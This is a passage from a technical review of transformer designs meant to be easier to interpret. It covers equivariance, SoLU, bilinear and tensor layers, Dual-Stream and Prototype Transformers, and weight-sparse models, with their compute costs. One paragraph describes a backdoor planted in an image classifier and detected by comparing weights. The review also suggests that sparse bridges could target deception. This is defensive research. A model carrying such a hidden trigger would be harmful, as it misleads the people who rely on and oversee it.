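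Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, provide the clearest evidence of a geometric prior fading. None of their models has built-in rotational equivariance, but they can add encodings that supply angles and distances directly. These are the results for all molecule types together:

| Weights | Training examples | Force error, with encodings | Force error, without | Increase |
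|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | 4M | 9.35 | 10.21 | 9% |
| 35M | 102M | 6.61 | 7.22 | 9% |
| 85M | 4M | 6.88 | 7.55 | 10% |
| 85M | 102M | 5.10 | 5.23 | 3% |

The encodings lost most of their value only when both the model and the dataset were large. Then the version without them predicted energies slightly better and ran more than three times as fast. Letting every atom attend to every other atom still clearly helped at both dataset sizes. However, this experiment tested the effect of giving the model hints about geometry, not the effect of guaranteeing symmetry.

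These results suggest that equivariance is unlikely to have a steadily widening advantage, at least over well-designed alternatives. A constant saving in compute remains plausible, but it depends heavily on how well the software runs. Lippmann and Hamprecht also call the evidence conflicting and advise against a general rule for or against equivariance.

### Why an exact prior might keep paying

There is a mathematical reason to expect an exact symmetry to do better at scale than an approximate one. Take any model and average its predictions over all rotations: rotate the molecule, predict the forces, rotate them back, and take the mean. Call this average the symmetric part of the model, and whatever is left over the remainder. If all orientations are equally common in the data, then

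squared error of the model = squared error of the symmetric part + mean squared size of the remainder

If the symmetry is exact, the remainder is all error, and removing it can only help. But an approximate symmetry may leave some real information in the remainder, such as the fact that sky tends to be at the top of a photo. A network that cannot represent this information will always make some error, however much data it is trained on, so with enough data a less constrained network should overtake it.

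This argument explains why an exact prior need not become a handicap. It doesn't explain why the prior should keep helping, because an unconstrained network's remainder also shrinks with training. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh averaged their unconstrained network's predictions over rotations, the loss fell by a constant factor, but the benefit soon levelled off and the exponent did not change. Any lasting advantage must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps from not having to learn the same pattern in many orientations. The argument also leaves out that an equivariant network has to respect the symmetry in every layer, which can exclude useful intermediate steps even though the final answer is symmetric.

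AlphaFold 3 is a weaker counterexample than it appears. The laws governing proteins are as symmetric as those governing water, but many of the assumptions its designers removed were not exact. Frames and angles tailored to amino acids fit other molecules badly, so one would expect such assumptions to fade as a system becomes more general.

AlphaFold 3 also lost unusually little by giving up built-in rotational symmetry. Its main network works on relations between pairs of tokens before any coordinates exist, so only the diffusion model has to learn about rotations. The input sequence has no orientation, and the predicted structure is equally correct whichever way it faces. In a simulation, by contrast, a small error in a force's direction affects every later step. AlphaFold 3 is thus compatible with the idea that exact priors continue to help, but it shows that the benefit can be too small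 to justify a more complicated design.

Apart from any gain in accuracy, equivariance makes one aspect of a network's behaviour certain on every possible input, without anyone having to inspect its weights. People who want interpretability would value that certainty. But the constraint avoids excluding the right answer only because it matches an exact physical law, and no comparable law requires a good model of text to have mostly zero weights or one concept per neuron.

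## Transformer layers redesigned to be easier to read

Unlike the designers of convolutional and equivariant networks, some researchers have changed one part of a language model specifically so that people can follow what it does, then measured any loss in capability. The redesigns below keep most of the standard transformer and change it less than setting most weights to zero or routing predictions through named concepts would.

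### Softmax linear units

Shortly before *Toy Models of Superposition*, the same group at Anthropic tried to discourage superposition with a small change to the MLP. Their usual nonlinear function was GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced it with one that makes neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

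Softmax exponentiates each number in a list and divides by the total, which gives positive proportions that sum to one. Suppose four neurons have inputs (4, 1, 4, 1). The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the proportions are 0.476 and 0.024. Multiplying each input by its proportion gives outputs of (1.9, 0.024, 1.9, 0.024), which increases the ratio between strong and weak neurons from 4 to about 80.

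SoLU also penalises signals that are spread across neurons. It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged, at (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but SoLU shrinks it to a quarter of that, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Training should therefore favour giving each feature its own neuron.

On its own, the change made SoLU models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Matching an ordinary model's performance with the same amount of training text would take roughly 1.4 to 2 times the compute. The greater loss at larger sizes also suggests a lower scaling exponent. Elhage and colleagues expected something like this if superposition is useful to the model.

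Adding layer normalisation after SoLU then removed the performance penalty. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries average zero and have a standard spread. Nobody had tuned the settings for SoLU, yet the new models, which ranged from 10 million to 50 billion weights, performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, a difference in loss of about 0.01. Training was less than 1% slower.

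To test how readable the neurons were, members of the team looked at text snippets that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They had a minute or two to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. At the largest size, 64 layers, the rates were 42% and 33%. That comparison used only 60 neurons from each model, so the 9-point gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

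The normalisation that restored performance probably also restored superposition. SoLU reduces a weak pattern such as (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0), and a stronger one, (4, 0, 4, 0), to (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0). After normalisation, both become (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU can therefore reduce a feature spread over many neurons to a faint signal, only for normalisation to return it to full strength. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be about something else. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the theory.

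Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement but warned that the hidden features could create a false sense of understanding. They later became more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is less active.

Anthropic's researchers then turned to a post hoc method. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with ordinary MLP neurons as with these learned features. If so, there was less need to redesign the neurons than people thought in 2022.

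### Bilinear layers and SwiGLU

The best-performing MLPs today multiply two lists of numbers together. A gated layer computes

P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

where W, V and P are weight matrices, σ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. SwiGLU uses the function Swish, z·sigmoid(z), for σ. A bilinear layer leaves σ out.

This omission makes it possible to analyse the weights without running the model. Take a bilinear neuron with two inputs and the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its output is

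(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

Multiplying out the weights shows that the inputs don't interact, although the weights seem to mix them. In general, each output is a sum of terms b_ij·x_i·x_j, and the table of coefficients b_ij describes that output completely. With ReLU, by contrast, the effect of an input depends on which neurons are on.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, simplified these tables with a standard method from linear algebra. It rewrites an output as

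λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

so that each direction v contributes separately, with a weight λ. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the leading directions for "5" included detectors for its top stroke, and a handful of directions per digit almost fully preserved accuracy. In a small language model, they found a circuit that reverses the expected sentiment after "not". But that analysis relied on sparse autoencoders to supply meaningful inputs and outputs, so the bilinear design had not replaced post hoc methods.

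Bilinear layers were in the original comparison that introduced SwiGLU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, trained models with equal numbers of weights and equal compute to fill in missing text:

| Layer | Nonlinear function | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP | ReLU | 1.677 |
| Ordinary MLP | GeLU | 1.679 |
| Gated | sigmoid | 1.663 |
| Gated (bilinear) | none | 1.648 |
| Gated (SwiGLU) | Swish | 1.636 |
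| Gated (GEGLU) | GeLU | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer kept about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU, so most of the benefit came from the multiplication. Shazeer offered no explanation for the results and attributed them to "divine benevolence". *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) also measured a lower loss for SwiGLU than for the original transformer, 1.806 against 1.865. Many language models now use SwiGLU, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, but *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for its success as poorly understood.

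The remaining gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU is small. On simple children's stories, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 for a bilinear model with about 30 million weights and 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes over the data. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU, though faster code for SwiGLU might widen the gap again.

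The researchers also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. Swish can be written with an adjustable parameter β, as z·sigmoid(βz), which becomes linear when β is zero, so they gradually lowered β during extra training. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted model with the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion used 400 million tokens, about 0.01% of TinyLlama's original training data.

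### Replacing attention as well

A model with bilinear MLPs still uses softmax in its attention layers, so attention needs a similar change to make nearly the whole model analysable in the same way. Bilinear attention computes two sets of query-key scores and multiplies them together, without softmax. A model with both changes is called a "tensor transformer", and its computation consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications.

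In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four models with about 500 million weights until they reached a loss of 3.0. Bilinear MLPs did about as well as SwiGLU. Also changing the attention raised the number of training batches needed by about 4%. That version had 10% more weights, though, and Riggs estimated that the true difference could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. Smaller tensor models did much worse than ordinary ones, possibly because the training settings had been optimised for softmax attention at that size.

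The batch count also doesn't measure speed. Ordinary attention ran much faster because it has specialised GPU code. In theory, bilinear attention could be faster on long texts, because without softmax the multiplications can be reordered so that their number grows in proportion to the text's length. For heads with 128 dimensions, this reduces the arithmetic for texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. But bilinear attention can express fewer patterns than ordinary attention.

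A fully tensor-based model permits analyses that seem out of reach for ordinary networks. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) developed a similarity score computed from the weights of two such models. It equals one only if the models implement the same function, up to a positive scale factor. The researchers trained an image classifier to recognise house numbers, then added a backdoor that made it label any image with a small black diamond as a "9". Comparing outputs on clean images did not reveal the change, but the score did, and it linked the change to the "9" output. However, detecting a backdoor this way requires a clean version of the model for comparison, and the only language model they tested had two layers and no MLPs.

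The 2026 survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* says that in interpretability, tensor theory contributes description, not efficiency. One recent design offers both. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) built MLPs with a vast number of neurons, of which each token uses only a tiny fraction. Once a token's neurons are selected, the layer applies a purely linear function to it. Removing the usual nonlinearity improved the perplexity of a model with 1.2 billion weights from 20.6, with the best of three nonlinear functions, to 18.2. If the irreducible loss is 1.9 and the scaling exponent is 0.093, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for other data, the nonlinear version would need about 3.6 times the compute to match the linear version's performance.

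The new layers also did well against ordinary MLPs, SwiGLU and mixtures of experts at four small compute budgets. This is the clearest case here of a simplification that helps both goals. But Schug studied legibility only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In that model, tokens with related meanings often used similar sets of neurons, so the sets for "dog" resembled those for other animals. But for some words, such as "wore", the closest matches had no apparent connection. The choice of neurons still depends on the input, so the weights alone don't reveal what the model will do.

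### The Dual-Stream Transformer

In an ordinary transformer, attention and the MLPs write to the same residual stream, which makes it hard to tell which contributed what. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the stream in two. Attention writes only to a "token stream" and the MLPs write only to a "context stream", though the MLPs and the queries and keys of attention still take the sum of both as input.

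They also limited how attention heads exchange information. At one extreme, the heads are fully independent. In the recommended version, called Kronecker mixing, a single number controls how much each head receives from each other head. With six heads, this replaces a matrix of 266,256 entries with a table of 36 numbers that a person can inspect.

In a model with about 29 million weights, trained on school materials, Kronecker mixing raised the validation loss from 2.42 to 2.48, or 2.5%. Isolating the heads in attention alone raised it to 2.50, and isolating the matching parts of the MLPs as well raised it to 2.62, or 8%. These increases are relative to a baseline that already had two streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, so the full increase in loss over an ordinary transformer is larger than these percentages.

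Translating these figures into compute requires the irreducible loss E, which nobody has measured for this corpus. The 1.9 used above is too high, because one of the models reached a loss of 1.80. With an exponent of 0.093, the compute multipliers are:

| Change | Total loss | E = 0 | E = 1.0 | E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker mixing | 2.42 → 2.48 | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.0× |
| Fully independent heads | 2.42 → 2.62 | 2.3× | 4.1× | 8.3× |
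| Splitting the stream | 2.58 → 2.67 | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.4× |

Since E is certainly above zero, offsetting an 8% increase in total loss is likely to take several times as much compute. Splitting the stream and using Kronecker mixing together would take about 2 to 5 times as much, if their effects multiply. This estimate somewhat overstates the disadvantage of Kronecker mixing, which also removes about 3 million weights and their arithmetic.

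The measurements are not very reliable. In a test of different numbers of heads, a Kronecker model had a loss of 2.84, while one with nearly the same description had a loss of 2.48 elsewhere. That unexplained difference is six times the increase in loss attributed to Kronecker mixing. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that such increases may be greater in larger models trained on more varied text.

Some evidence suggests that isolating attention heads makes them more specialised. One head in a model with independent attention picked out the word a pronoun referred to in 48% of cases, whereas heads in the unrestricted model did so in 25–30%. Increasing the number of heads from 4 to 16 made their attention patterns more distinct and slightly lowered the loss, so specialisation need not reduce performance.

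### The Prototype Transformer

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaced attention with 32 channels per layer. Each channel has a prototype, a vector learned in training. The layer compares each token with every prototype and adds information from the token to each channel in proportion to how well the token matches that channel's prototype. Each channel keeps a running average of this information, in which older tokens gradually count for less. The layer then retrieves information for the current token from the channels whose prototypes match it best.

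Each channel stores only an average, so putting unrelated information in the same channel blurs it. This should lead each channel to specialise in a concept. Storing averages also means long texts take less computation to process. Doubling a text's length doubles the work, whereas with ordinary attention it quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens.

The largest models had 12 layers and a width of 512, and trained on a dataset of 250 million tokens. The baselines were a transformer in the style of Meta's LLaMA models and two existing designs whose cost also grows in proportion to length, Mamba and DeltaNet:

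| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Language-understanding score | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 | 55.1 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 11.9 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 | 67.6 | 25.2 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 3.5 |

An AI judge preferred the Prototype Transformer's writing to the LLaMA-style model's, with ratings that imply a win rate of about 57%. The Prototype Transformer did worse on the other measures and trained at less than half the speed.

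The design's disadvantage seems to have grown with scale. Yordanov and colleagues say that it scales well because its perplexity was 15.0% higher than the LLaMA-style model's in small experiments and 14.3% higher in the large one. But a constant percentage gap in perplexity is a constant gap in loss, which takes a larger multiple of compute to close as the loss falls. If the irreducible loss is 1.9 and the scaling exponent for compute is 0.093, the design needed about 1.8 times as much compute to match the LLaMA-style model in the small experiments and 2.8 times as much in the large one. These figures are rough because the models repeated a small dataset.

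The evidence that the Prototype Transformer is efficient is also weak so far. It generates text faster than the LLaMA-style model only from 32,000 tokens onwards, and the large version was trained on passages of 512 tokens. In smaller models, its perplexity got worse when the passages grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens (80.7 to 83.0), while the LLaMA-style model's improved slightly. Widening the model mostly fixed this, but nobody has shown that it performs well at the lengths where it would save time.

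GPT-5.1 rated how clearly each prototype stood for a single theme, based on the ten passages that activated it most. Prototypes averaged 6.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the better set of sparse autoencoder features from the LLaMA-style model and 5.0 for that model's attention heads. The average prototype still covered about four unrelated themes. The ratings also relied only on the strongest activations, a method that Elhage and colleagues came to distrust.

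Interventions provide better evidence. Disabling a prototype associated with women lowered the probability of the word "women" in test sentences by only 3% on average and 17% at most, and it barely affected predictions overall. However, the MLPs are ordinary SwiGLU layers, so a large part of the model is no easier to interpret than before.

### Is a near-zero cost low enough?

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that companies would be unlikely to spend millions of dollars more on an equally capable model, even for dramatic gains in interpretability. By that standard, SoLU with normalisation and bilinear layers are cheap enough, but the Dual-Stream and Prototype Transformers are too expensive in their current form.

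Bilinear layers are particularly informative because they avoid the software problem that held back convolutional networks. A developer who already uses SwiGLU could switch by deleting one function. Yet SwiGLU remains the standard, partly because its performance results came out in 2020, three years before the argument that bilinear layers are easier to interpret. It also performs slightly better, and even a 6% saving in training costs is worth $6 million on a $100 million run.

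A developer would have to weigh that saving against an interpretability benefit that nobody has demonstrated in a frontier model. The benefit can also change with scale. SoLU's had nearly disappeared at 50 billion weights, even though its performance held up. Developers can already study their existing models with sparse autoencoders and similar tools, so they would gain less from switching.

So developers probably won't adopt an interpretable layer just because it performs almost as well as a standard one. SwiGLU spread because it directly lowered the loss, even though no one understood why it worked. An interpretable layer would need either a similar gain, which Schug found at small scale, or a use that developers value. Riggs doubts that companies would deploy tensor transformers as frontier models if they scaled much worse, say by 50%, but suggests they could still be worthwhile for narrow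 tasks where failures have serious consequences, such as driving.

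## Transformers with most weights set to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream, so tracing what one neuron depends on quickly leads to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. This constraint is far more drastic than the redesigns in the previous section. A neuron with only a few connections cannot spread a concept across much of the residual stream, which should discourage superposition. Sparsity made simple behaviours much easier to trace, but the models took enormously more compute to train and run.

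### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 entries, or channels, and they learned to predict Python code written by other OpenAI models. In each training step, the optimiser adjusts all the weights as usual. The procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contained 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and could keep two weights, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes its absolute value larger than that of a weight that would otherwise be kept.

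Training starts with a fully dense model, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily to its target over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues also limited activations, though less strictly, usually keeping the strongest quarter at each point in the model.

A model's sparsity and size can be chosen separately. A dense 100 by 100 matrix has 10,000 nonzero weights, as does a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix in which one weight in a hundred is nonzero. Each neuron has 100 connections in the small matrix and about 10 in the large one. The wider model therefore has more neurons available to represent separate concepts, and each neuron has fewer connections for a person to trace.

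Even a very sparse model has too many connections to read all at once, so the researchers looked for the part that performs one narrow task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to work out from earlier lines whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers pruned the model to a small circuit of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. Deleting a node means holding it at its average value over the training data, so that it no longer carries information about the input. The researchers chose which nodes to delete through a second round of optimisation, which penalised both errors on the task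 and the number of nodes remaining. They sought the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

### How a model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

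1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as the information to copy.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is always positive. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, and copies its type to the current position.
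4. A positive result raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative result that of a single mark.

For example, suppose the match between query and key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of ten other tokens. Softmax gives the opening mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or 94% of the attention. If the second neuron's signal is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head's output is about +0.94 or −0.94.

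The model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is deleted, but fails when only the circuit is deleted. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them, so the components must contribute to other behaviour too. Some of the nodes, but not all, had the same meaning throughout the training data. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

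Another of the three let them predict a mistake. The task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

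### Legibility against capability

The sparse model's circuits were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size shrank its circuits but raised its loss. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights reduced both. A larger model can therefore recover the capability that sparsity removes, at least at this scale. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

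The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. By comparison, the Dual-Stream Transformer's estimated multiplier was about 2 to 5. If the scaling exponent is 0.093, the figure used earlier for small transformers, a sparse model trained with the same compute as a dense one would have a reducible loss roughly 50–90% higher. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

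### Why GPUs penalise scattered zeros

A GPU normally takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. In the example above, unless it skips the zeros, it would do a million multiplications per token for the wide sparse matrix and 10,000 for the small dense one, although both have the same number of nonzero weights.

Skipping the zero weights is difficult because the fastest parts of a GPU, called tensor cores, multiply rectangular blocks of numbers. The chip copies each block from neighbouring places in memory and uses every number in it many times. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip has to fetch them one by one, and there are no full blocks to multiply. The GPU's general-purpose units can work on individual weights, but they are much slower. For Nvidia's H100, Gao and colleagues give speeds of about 989 trillion operations per second for the tensor cores and about 60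 trillion for everything else.

At those peak rates, a matrix with scattered weights takes about 16 times as long as a dense matrix with equally many nonzero weights, so skipping zeros would save time only if fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. In practice, the researchers found that it saved time when fewer than 1% were. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), ordinary processors (CPUs) handle scattered zeros better, but software support is also limited on CPUs because GPUs are faster overall and dominate the field.

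Nvidia's tensor cores do support one regular pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and a matrix with 99.9% zeros gains no more than one with 50%. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the pattern is also awkward for training, because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, uses the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the zeros no longer line up as the hardware requires. Forcing existing models into the pattern can also make them much less accurate. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports that it cut a Qwen3 model's reasoning accuracy from 54% to 15%. A milder pattern, with a quarter of the weights set to zero, preserved accuracy, and new software made a model with that pattern run up to 1.33 times as fast.

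Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights could not match a dense one. On a dense chip, numbers can pass from one multiplier to the next through short wires, which leaves room for many multipliers. A sparse chip needs wiring that can carry any weight to any multiplier, and this takes up space, so the chip will always do fewer multiplications for its size.

This argument seems right, but it doesn't show how large the remaining gap would be. It also concerns only the speed of each multiplication, so a sparse model could in principle still be more efficient if it needed far fewer of them. The results slightly support this idea, since widening a model made the same number of nonzero weights more useful, but the researchers don't expect sparse models to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

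### Costs that better engineering could reduce

Part of the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from how Gao and colleagues trained their models. They explored faster code for sparse matrices but did not use it in training, because rebuilding the rest of their software around it would have slowed their research.

Such code would not be enough by itself. For each weight matrix, training requires three large multiplications: one computes the layer's output, one passes the error signal back to earlier layers, and one computes how each weight should change. The first two involve the sparse weights, but the third multiplies two dense matrices. In a dense model all three take the same amount of arithmetic, so even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times as fast. Most results of the third multiplication end up unused, but the procedure needs them to identify which weights are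 now largest. The researchers suggest estimating these results or updating the choice of weights less often.

They list several other problems that they consider solvable:

- The optimiser stores running averages for every weight, including those at zero.
- Training begins with a dense model, which would be very expensive at a large scale. In some experiments, a much faster reduction in nonzero weights gave a similar final loss.
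- Many neurons stop responding to anything and are wasted.

Training could probably be made much more efficient, since a later reimplementation by the researcher Jacob Drori trained about three times as fast. But even after all these fixes, the models would still be roughly sixteen times less efficient per useful multiplication on current GPUs. Developers are unlikely to accept anything close to that for legibility alone.

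### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit is useful only if it shows what the complete model does, but pruning might assemble a new solution from the model's parts. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested for this problem in two-layer models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than a dense one, although the difference was less consistent on one of three tasks.

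Drori then invented a nonsensical task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "when" if it contains a girl's name and with "is" if it contains a boy's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. Nothing in the training stories would have taught the model the nonsensical rule, so pruning must have created this behaviour.

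A second test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second person's. The complete model wasn't using this shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that nearly always failed on same-gender sentences. In other circuits, individual nodes responded to different things before and after pruning.

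Drori blames the pruning method rather than weight-sparse training. Most of these circuits also came from a variant that sets deleted nodes to zero instead of their average. This variant produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. When averages were used, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits don't meet stricter standards of faithfulness either. The objection is weaker against their bracket-counting result, because the mistake they predicted also occurred in the unpruned model. It applies more to the sixteenfold difference in circuit size, which depends entirely on what pruning finds. Drori proposes measuring this difference again with a method that requires circuits to behave like the model.

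### What individual weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by studying single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules to describe those places, for example that the current token is "import" or "from".

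To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule recovers most of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little. They counted a weight as interpretable if its best rule passed reliably on ten samples of new text:

| Model | Training data | Interpretable share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
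| Sparse, from Drori | children's stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | children's stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | varied text | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on children's stories. The share of nonzero weights with a reliable description is about six times as high in the sparse one. But most nonzero weights in both sparse models had no reliable description. This may be partly because the rules used to describe them can refer to nearby tokens but not to ideas such as whether a phrase describes a person.

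The score for one weight in the string-closing circuit depended heavily on which rules were allowed. This weight makes a closing quotation mark less likely while a string is still open. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, below the passing score of 0.75. When rules could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. That rule still describes only when the weight matters and doesn't explain what it computes.

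### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

Sparse activations are easier to run efficiently on GPUs than sparse weights. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a mild penalty on activity could leave over 99% of MLP activations at zero with a negligible effect on performance. New GPU code used this sparsity to speed up training and inference. The purpose was efficiency, but Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used the same kind of sparsity in *Sparse Transformer* to make neurons easier to understand.

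Their five-layer model was also trained on children's stories. In each MLP, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active on a given token. GPT-4o-mini described a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on other passages. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For a dense model with the same number of neurons, the figure was 67%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width.

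The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach the same loss as the dense model. It must compute the input to all of them before choosing the strongest eight, so its MLPs take at least four times as much arithmetic. That increase is large, but much smaller than the increase for sparse weights. Nobody has shown that it would stay this small in a model trained on more varied text.

Korznikov and colleagues intend the model mainly as a testbed for post hoc methods. Researchers usually cannot tell whether the features that a sparse autoencoder finds are the ones the model uses. In this model the active neurons are known, so researchers can check. Transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP, recovered the neurons' outputs much better than sparse autoencoders, with an average similarity of 0.71 against 0.47 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers also trained a dense layer of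 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones, much as the superposition hypothesis predicts. However, the researchers had imposed this compression by design.

### Using sparse models to explain dense ones

A sparse model can be useful as a testbed even if no developer adopts its design. It can also be useful when connected to an existing dense model, which Gao and colleagues did with "bridges". Before every attention layer and MLP, a bridge translates the activations of each model into those of the other. Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model and the bridges together, penalizing inaccurate translation. They also ran computations that started in one model and finished in the other, and penalized differences from the dense model's predictions. A researcher can then change an understandable part of the sparse model and translate that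 change into the dense one.

Two tests of this used a four-layer dense model. In the first, changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the model much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In the second, a channel was changed so that a line with "return True" resembled one with "while True", which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

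These results are preliminary, and building a sparse counterpart to a complete frontier model would be far too expensive. Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. The sparse model may also reach the same answers as the original in a different way. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention of an already trained GPT-2 sparse, and the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%. Such a difference would make the sparse model a poor guide to the original, though it would not matter to someone who deployed the sparse model itself.

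OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways around the inefficiency, which are to extract sparse circuits from dense models or to find more efficient ways of training for interpretability. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach, without training a separate sparse model. It approximates a trained weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. The values that pass from A to B have few connections on either side, and researchers can prune them like neurons.

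They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 in this way. After further training, the model had a loss of 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but used about 140 times as much text. The extracted circuits were about as small on two of four tasks and held up better on the other two. However, the number of nonzero weights was still about a third of the original total, whereas the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues keep one in a thousand. It is unclear whether extraction could produce anything as easy to follow as the string-closing circuit.

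If it could, developers would have even less reason to adopt weight-sparse models. Leo Gao doesn't present adoption as the goal. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls having to pretrain an interpretable model a drawback of the method, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

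## Mixture-of-experts models

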